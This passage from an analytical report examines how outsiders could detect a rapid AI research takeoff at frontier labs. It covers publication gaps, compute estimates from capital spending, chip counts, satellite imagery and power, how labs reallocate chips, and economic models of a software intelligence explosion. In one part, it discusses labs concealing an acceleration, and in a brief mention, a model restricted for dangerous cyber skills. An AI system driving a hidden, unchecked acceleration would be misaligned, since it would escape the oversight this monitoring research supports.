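Knowing more about how labs behave in a takeoff would hardly make their silence stronger evidence. Even if every accelerating lab hid its methods, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, because so many labs would hide theirs anyway. A lab that already discloses nothing also can't become more secretive. OpenAI scored zero on compute and on basic facts about its model, so a takeoff could not have lowered those scores.

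On the same assumptions, publication would be stronger evidence than silence. The chance that a lab publishes its methods is 5 percent with a speedup and 20 percent without one, so publication would lower the estimated chance of a speedup from 10 percent to about 3 percent. In the fission example, silence was the stronger evidence. Publication would only be this informative if the methods were the lab's latest, because a company with a faster way of working could reveal what it did two years ago with little risk to its lead.

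A lab that stopped publishing figures on how much AI contributes to its research would be more revealing than one that kept its methods secret. If a lab had a 50 percent chance of stopping within a year when AI had sharply sped up its research, and a 20 percent chance otherwise, then its stopping would raise a 10 percent estimate of a sharp speedup to about 22 percent. Both chances are guesses, because publishing these figures is too new a practice to have a track record. A lab might also stop because its lawyers advised it to or because its progress was disappointing.

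### Gaps and results that would mean more

A subject that vanished abruptly from several labs' publications would be closer to what Flerov saw. DeepMind lists about 78 papers a year. If a tenth of them concern one subject, about four papers on it should appear every six months, and the probability of seeing none by chance is about 2 percent. An outsider could therefore notice the gap fairly quickly.

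DeepMind's embargo would create the same gap without any speedup. If the lab began holding every paper on a subject for six months, readers would see none for half a year and then the usual number again. To tell this from a speedup, they would have to wait longer than the embargo or find a matching gap elsewhere. OpenAI's list is too short to show such a gap, with about six posts a year on all subjects. A subject that makes up a tenth of them would appear less than once a year, so its absence would mean little until it had lasted about five years.

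If several labs stopped publishing on a subject at the same time, one company's policy could not explain it. They might still share an ordinary reason, such as a new law or a government request to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Silence about automated AI research would be the most suspicious, especially if the same labs kept publishing on other sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity.

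Researchers who stop publishing are another possible sign, but frontier labs have few regular authors to follow. Only eight people at OpenAI have written five or more papers, so a couple of job changes could look like a pattern. Many researchers change jobs. Fortune (2026) described a difficult year at DeepMind, with prominent departures, delayed models and a dispute with staff over defence contracts. Someone who leaves for those reasons drops out of DeepMind's publications even if the lab's research is slowing down.

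It would be more telling if a group of specialists stayed at a lab but all stopped publishing at about the same time. Even then, the lab might have moved them to product work. In the Ioannidis study, 38 percent of company authors also held posts at universities or research institutes. People with both roles may keep publishing their academic work while saying nothing about their work for the company.

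Labs also publish results without the methods behind them, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts of October 2026. A correct proof shows what the unreleased model can do, but not how OpenAI trained it, how much compute it used or how often it failed. The missing method is little evidence of a rapid takeoff, because OpenAI also didn't explain how it trained the model behind the olympiad result it announced in July 2025. The difficulty of the mathematics and the date when the lab first became able to do it matter more.

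### Chinese and academic research as a substitute

Chinese researchers publish some of what the American labs withhold. Stanford HAI found that China leads the world in AI publications and citations. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba also let anyone download their main models, and they disclose far more about how those models work than OpenAI or Google do about theirs.

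Outsiders can use openly described models to check whether a closed lab's results require a secret method. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model. DeepSeek had described R1's architecture in detail, so reaching that level did not require an architecture known only to an American lab. If a closed model is well ahead of every open one, secret methods may account for part of the lead, but extra compute alone could explain it.

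The comparison works only for models the public can use. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's top model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That comparison left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using.

Chinese developers are also less open than their downloadable models suggest. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba disclosed the compute used in its final training run, and both scored below the average of all 13 companies on the transparency index. They too have commercial reasons to keep secrets, and might stop publishing their methods if those methods gave them a clear lead.

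Universities publish more freely, but they rarely train frontier models. They produced two of the 102 notable models of 2025, while companies produced 93. Academics can test an idea on a small model and publish the result, but they may not be able to tell whether it works at the largest scale. The pace of academic research is also a poor guide to a lab's pace. If an internal model that nobody else can use speeds up a lab's research, academic work will continue at its old pace. It could speed up only after the lab released the model or others built an equally good one.

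Even when scientists have useful AI tools, the number of papers they publish may not reveal much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a sharp rise in the share of mathematics preprints that disclose substantial use of AI, from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in the first 20 days of August. Some of this rise may have occurred because mathematicians became more willing to disclose their use of AI. In June 2026, before the August figure was available, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found only weak evidence of a big acceleration in the number of preprints. A later rise in that number would also be hard to interpret, because AI makes papers easier to write, so people could publish more without discovering anything faster.

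## Estimating a lab's compute from spending, chips and power

Even if a lab leaves its methods out of its papers, outsiders can estimate its compute without its help by tracking spending, chip purchases, data centre construction and electricity supply. These estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of two, but outsiders have much more trouble working out what the lab does with the compute.

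### Spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest data-centre operators, publish spending plans early in the year and revise them as they report their results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

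Other counts differ slightly. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald puts spending at over $515 billion, and the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts it at $496.7 billion. The lower figure covers purchases of property and equipment, while the higher one probably also includes some leases.

This gap of about 4 percent matters much less than what the money buys. Some of the money pays for fixed assets other than data centres, and the four companies use much of their computing capacity themselves or rent it to customers other than AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power that goes to servers and network equipment. At that price, $740 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts if the companies spent it all on AI data centres.

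OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so most of the hardware appears in their suppliers' accounts, alongside hardware used by other customers. The labs' own accounts are more useful but arrive late. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the six months to the end of June, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

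Future commitments are harder to determine. The figure of roughly $800 billion for Anthropic is an outside estimate because the company redacted the total in the public version of its prospectus, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade. The two figures count different things, so the true total may not lie between them.

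### Chips

Chip sales indicate computing capacity more directly than budgets do. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' revenue, average chip prices and company disclosures to estimate how many AI chips exist and how many each of the largest owners has. It assumes that a chip goes into use between half a quarter and two quarters after its maker records the sale. Makers report sales every quarter, so outsiders may learn of new chips at about the time they go into use.

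Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google says little about where it deploys them.

A chip's owner may rent it out, so ownership alone doesn't show which lab uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate what each lab uses. Suppliers' filings sometimes give a hint. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue, and OpenAI describes itself in those words.

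Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that labs have used widely since 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
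| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then, so total chip sales are a poor guide to how much compute the labs have.

OpenAI is the only one of these labs to have disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute both from power and from reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the spending estimate was only 6 percent lower than the power estimate, but for the end of 2024 it was 506,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 384,000 from power.

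The estimate for Anthropic depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, its rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a check, Epoch AI estimated that an Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or some 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated total. DeepMind's range is wide mainly because Google does not disclose how much of its compute DeepMind gets.

These estimates were also more than eight months old when they came out in September 2026. If OpenAI's power had kept tripling every year, it would have doubled in that time.

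### Buildings and electricity

Construction gives the longest warning. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites take just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

This warning comes too early to be strong evidence of a takeoff that lasts months, because companies would have ordered the buildings before the takeoff began, whether or not one was coming. A lab that suddenly wanted more compute could rent space in an existing data centre, as Anthropic does from SpaceX.

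To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI buys sharper images and counts the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

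Experts using similar evidence can disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks an Amazon site in Indiana as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read satellite images.

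Missing sites may be a bigger problem than errors about known sites. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list of AI supercomputers covered only 10 to 20 percent of capacity in early 2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered about 45 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Sites below 100 MW are easiest to miss, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Pilz and colleagues also expect companies to spread single training runs over several sites as power becomes scarce, which would make it harder to match a run to a building.

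Permits and grid records provide some evidence of a data centre's power demand. Data centres in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the applications may list each generator's capacity. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have less backup than that. Grid operators sometimes announce large new users. If a company starts with its own gas turbines and connects to the grid later, the turbines need an air-quality permit too.

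Permits and grid requests describe plans, which may change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. The rules for connecting large users to the grid may also change. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, according to International Business Times UK.

Most of this evidence concerns how much power a site *could* use. Thermal images from drones can help show whether the site is running. But even with electricity meter readings, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the chips were serving customers or running experiments.

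### From megawatts to operations

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's ranking of September 2026 put it at about 946 MW. If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment, a site of that size could run:

946,000,000 W / 1,500 W ≈ 630,000 chips

Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that a training run gets 40 percent of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

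630,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^27 operations

The next table changes some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 630,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| True IT power is 1.4 times higher | 880,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| The 946 MW includes cooling and other overheads | 450,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| All chips are Nvidia GB200s | 1,150,000 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
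| All chips are GB200s, using 8-bit numbers | 1,150,000 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Utilization is 10 percent | 630,000 | 0.5 × 10^27 |
| The run uses half the site | 315,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 draws 2,090 watts and has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a site full of GB200s has about 1.8 times the computing power of an H100 site that draws the same power. The original estimate also uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

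Utilization is harder to find out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for two Chinese developers' main training runs. They assumed even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because much of that work is generating answers. At 10 percent utilization, the site would do a quarter of the work in the original estimate.

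The highest total in the table is about 14 times the lowest. An outsider who knew the site's power exactly would still face most of that uncertainty.

Better chips also make electricity a poor guide to growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's list of findings, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Over two years, power would grow about fivefold and compute about 11-fold.

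### What the chips are for

An outsider who knew exactly how much compute a site had would still have to find out who was using it, which is hard because contracts between labs and cloud companies are often secret. Even with a lab's total, they would need to know how much of it goes to research, which matters most for detecting a takeoff.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-studied case. Epoch AI combined press reports of the company's compute costs with its own estimates of what it cost to train the models OpenAI released. Roughly $5 billion of the approximately $6.8 billion in reported cloud spending went to research and development, and the remaining quarter or so went to serving customers. Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI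 did not release.

Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. An outsider who estimated a lab's research effort from the size of its released models would miss most of it. Research effort and model size can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while companies went on building data centres.

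In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Research took a smaller share than in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that spending on it rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. In the first half of 2026 it spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that the share for training, research and internal use rose from at least half to at least two thirds.

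A lab in a takeoff might well shift its compute like this. But Anthropic's customers were also paying far more for each dollar of computing they used, so the company could afford more research even if its research was not speeding up. The category also combines training with staff use of Claude, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its chips among kinds of work.

### How quickly a lab can move its compute

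OpenAI has published one detailed example of a lab reallocating chips between models. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous cyber skills. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline.

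These figures imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra before the change (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra's share of the total fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent, but the total fell by only about 2 percent. Nobody watching the buildings or their power supply would have had reason to notice the change. Outsiders learned of it a month later because OpenAI chose to publish it.

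The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed and exclude chips that serve customers. The starting point was also unusual, because OpenAI had already cut back this work after the Hugging Face incident, and most of the remaining Astra runs were tests of safety and security measures. The shift is still good evidence that a lab can redirect a large share of its research chips within a week.

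Moving chips from customers to research may be harder, because a lab has to keep its products running and may not control the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. However, Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all its work. If a lab had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with equal shares for research and customers, moving half of the customers' share to research would raise its research compute by 50 percent without new chips. Whether research could accelerate without extra compute is a separate question.

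### Signs of a shift to internal use

If a lab moved chips away from serving customers, the customers might notice stricter usage limits, higher prices or cancelled products, but all of these also have ordinary causes.

Labs ration access when demand grows faster than they can add chips. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute, as would be expected of a company with a fast-growing product. Labs also shift resources between products. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that OpenAI wound down its video app Sora and its Atlas browser and put more resources into Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's own researchers also use Codex, so the move could have helped both customers and research.

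Prices are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token (a small piece of text) for GPT-6 Astra, but the model was so efficient that each task cost much less. The price of a finished task is a better measure of how scarce compute is. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware.

Revenue might also fall behind capacity if a lab kept more chips for itself. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it will support. A large delivery could therefore look like a shift to internal use for several months. Anthropic's recent figures went the other way, with revenue per dollar of compute rising from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. (How well revenue reflects AI progress is another matter.)

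Several signs together would be stronger evidence than any one alone. Outsiders would have good reason to suspect that a lab was using its chips internally if its capacity kept growing while it limited access and raised the price of each task without earning more money, and if no other product was using the chips.

Some labs would gain little compute by cutting off their customers. If Anthropic had moved all the compute that served paying customers in early 2026 to its other uses, the compute for those uses would have grown by at most 37 percent (27 / 73), and the company would have lost its income. A lab that already keeps most of its compute for itself can begin a takeoff without taking any from its customers, so customers may never notice a shortage.

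## Whether research could speed up without more compute

A lab can shift only a limited number of chips from serving customers to research. Whether a takeoff would need new hardware depends on how far AI researchers could improve software with the chips they already have. If better algorithms alone can drive a takeoff, the lab's chip count and electricity use may stay on trend, and even perfect estimates of its compute would not reveal the takeoff. If progress depends on experiments, which run on chips, a lasting acceleration needs more hardware, which outsiders could detect.

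### The condition for a software-driven takeoff

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a takeoff could happen on fixed hardware. Their example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start, unless software reaches a limit first.

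Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. Eth and Davidson express these as *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, or 0.63 times at *r* = 3 and 1.35 times at *r* = 0.7. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1. Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is lower. If the first doubling takes a month, *r* = 0.7 gives roughly a 30-fold improvement in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think may be similar to recent yearly gains from software and hardware combined.

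Eth and Davidson's evidence for *r* comes mostly from Epoch AI's studies of past software. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a range of 1 to 4 because the studies leave out some sources of progress, such as improvements made after training. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while those in a software-driven takeoff would not. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of such a takeoff if AI could do all the research and hardware stayed fixed from then on.

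Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has since given a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a 60 percent chance that software alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

The historical estimates are uncertain even before adjusting for hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that studies often measure research effort by the number of papers in a field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique inspired by work on image recognition. Counting such contributions might raise *r*, because research effort has probably grown more slowly across the wider field than in the narrow one.

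### Labour, experiments and a ceiling on speed

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that a lack of compute could soon stop a software-driven takeoff. If research needs both insight and experiments, AI can supply more insight, but the number of experiments still depends on chips. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how well insight and experiments can replace each other in AI research. They cited American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, and concluded that a similar value would end the takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes their argument and replies to it.

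The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. It appears in a standard production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI labs:

*F* = [*w* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour (human or AI) and *w* is the weight of compute. Suppose *K* is 1 and both inputs have equal weight. If σ = 0.5, then *ρ* = −1 and the formula becomes *F* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*L*). Ten times the labour then gives about 1.8 times the research effort, and even unlimited labour only doubles it. If σ = 1, the formula becomes *F* = √*L*, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the effort, and effort can keep growing without limit as labour increases.

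| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Whitfill and Wu put *F* into a second equation:

rate of improvement in algorithms = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *φ* describes how past progress affects the next step. If *σ* is above 1, a runaway acceleration requires *φ* + *λ* to be above 1, which is possible given past evidence. If *σ* is below 1, *F* cannot grow past its ceiling, so *φ* alone has to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a *φ* above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce a runaway acceleration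 without any help from AI.

Even without a ceiling, the result depends on how much weight compute has relative to labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. If σ = 1, extra labour then counts for only a third as much as an equal increase in both inputs, so they divide *r* by three, which puts all their own estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson cut the range from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which is what equal weights for labour and compute would give. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below the threshold of 1.

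### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the labs' choices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, compute prices, staff numbers and research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simplest version of their model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour could largely replace compute.

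Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate drops to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without running more large experiments produces no extra progress.

Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, and the two versions explain this differently. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Labs would then spend a larger share on compute if it could replace people. The other uses the cost of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. In that case, the growing share is what we would expect if researchers could not do without such experiments.

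Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab and year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that far more went to experiments than to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1.

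Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further statistical analysis. Someone could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, or test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second experiment needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organisations other than the frontier labs could run it in full.

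### Smaller and better experiments

The main reply to Erdil and Barnett is that AI researchers could get more out of the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools around a model, need few large experiments.

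A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that labs can't run more of them without more compute. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments labs can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the most extreme bottleneck, in which σ is zero, but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck, since labs were also hiring quickly and total compute was growing.

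Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Studies of σ typically cover about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, while a takeoff could multiply AI labour by thousands. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Longer-run studies tend to find values closer to 1, perhaps because producers need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

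A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the note, imagined AI companies with their present staff but only one man with an abacus for compute. With a low σ, the formula would absurdly imply that modern chips could speed up their research only about fourfold.

Forethought guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, research could become about 30 times as fast before reaching the ceiling. Forethought based this guess partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and it calls the note rough. Despite the bottleneck, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

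*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses a finding that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. This is evidence that speeding up research would require more compute. If the best new methods work only at large scale, small experiments will miss many of them, and a lab with fixed compute will run out of methods it can use. But labs may have found large-scale methods because they expected their compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

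*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do. Its model leaves out compute bottlenecks on experiments. Its conditions for a takeoff therefore assume that compute for experiments doesn't limit progress, so the paper doesn't settle whether research could speed up without more compute.

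### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much more research a lab gets done when its models improve. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep going without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms

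They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at 6.5, meaning that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 15 points. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

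Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

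Both numbers could easily be wrong. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain came with the last four points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent, above the threshold. The threshold may also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent.

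A loop below the threshold can still speed up research, which METR judged had happened at Anthropic, but it can't keep accelerating progress unless staff or compute also grows. A loop above the threshold may later fall below it. If AI improves only some of the algorithms in a system, the others will eventually limit the whole system, and progress will stall after a "growth spurt".

### What would appear in compute data

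If software drives the takeoff, an outsider tracking chips and power would see ordinary growth, recently about 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI chips. What a lab does with its chips would change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI doing internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Eth and Davidson warn that compute would quickly become an outdated measure of what the leading labs can do, and that anyone following such a takeoff would need to monitor the labs' research and their most powerful internal models.

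Even if experiments are the bottleneck, research could speed up at first without new hardware, to at most twice the old pace at σ = 0.5 or five times at σ = 0.7. After that, the lab would need far more chips. Using Cunningham and colleagues' round figures, research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. To sustain twice that pace, effort would have to grow ninefold a year, and once AI labour was abundant, nearly all of that growth would have to come from compute. A lab could divert chips from serving customers for a few months, but it could not hide ninefold growth for a year.

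In Forethought's intermediate view, the compute bottleneck has little effect until AI labour has grown at least a thousandfold. Outsiders would then see a surge in chip orders only after much of the acceleration had happened. If software improvements alone were not enough, a more visible takeoff might still begin once AI could also design better chips. Forethought puts the odds of accelerating progress at about 50 percent with software alone and about 75 percent with chip design included.

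These disagreements determine how reassuring normal growth in compute should be. Suppose compute growth stays on trend in 90 percent of years without a takeoff, 20 percent of years with a takeoff that needs more hardware, and every year with a software-driven takeoff. A year of normal growth would then lower an observer's estimate of a takeoff from 10 percent to about 2 percent if every takeoff needed more hardware, but only to about 7 percent if half were software-driven.

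## What benchmarks, revenue and economic statistics would show

Outsiders who can't detect a software-driven takeoff from chips and power would have to look for its results. Faster research should eventually produce better models, then higher sales, and then changes in how other companies work and whom they employ. Each step adds delay and other possible explanations for the same numbers.

| Signal | When the first figure appears | What happens to it later | What else moves it |
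|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Within days of a model's release | Indexes re-estimate old scores | Training aimed at the tests |
| Prices | On release day | Labs issue new price lists | Competition, chip shortages |
| Lab revenue | About a month after the quarter, if the lab publishes accounts | Companies occasionally restate it | Chip supply, price cuts |
| Financial markets | Immediately | Nothing | Central banks, inflation, public debt |
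| Business adoption | Every two weeks in the United States | Questions change | Marketing, cheap subscriptions |
| Employment | Early the next month | Two monthly revisions, then an annual one | Interest rates, the business cycle |
| Productivity and output | Four to six weeks after the quarter | Revisions continue for years | Almost everything |

Employment figures would be a late sign of a rapid takeoff, even though the American government publishes them within weeks. AI affects them only after a lab has released a model, employers have bought it and managers have changed their hiring plans.

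### Test scores

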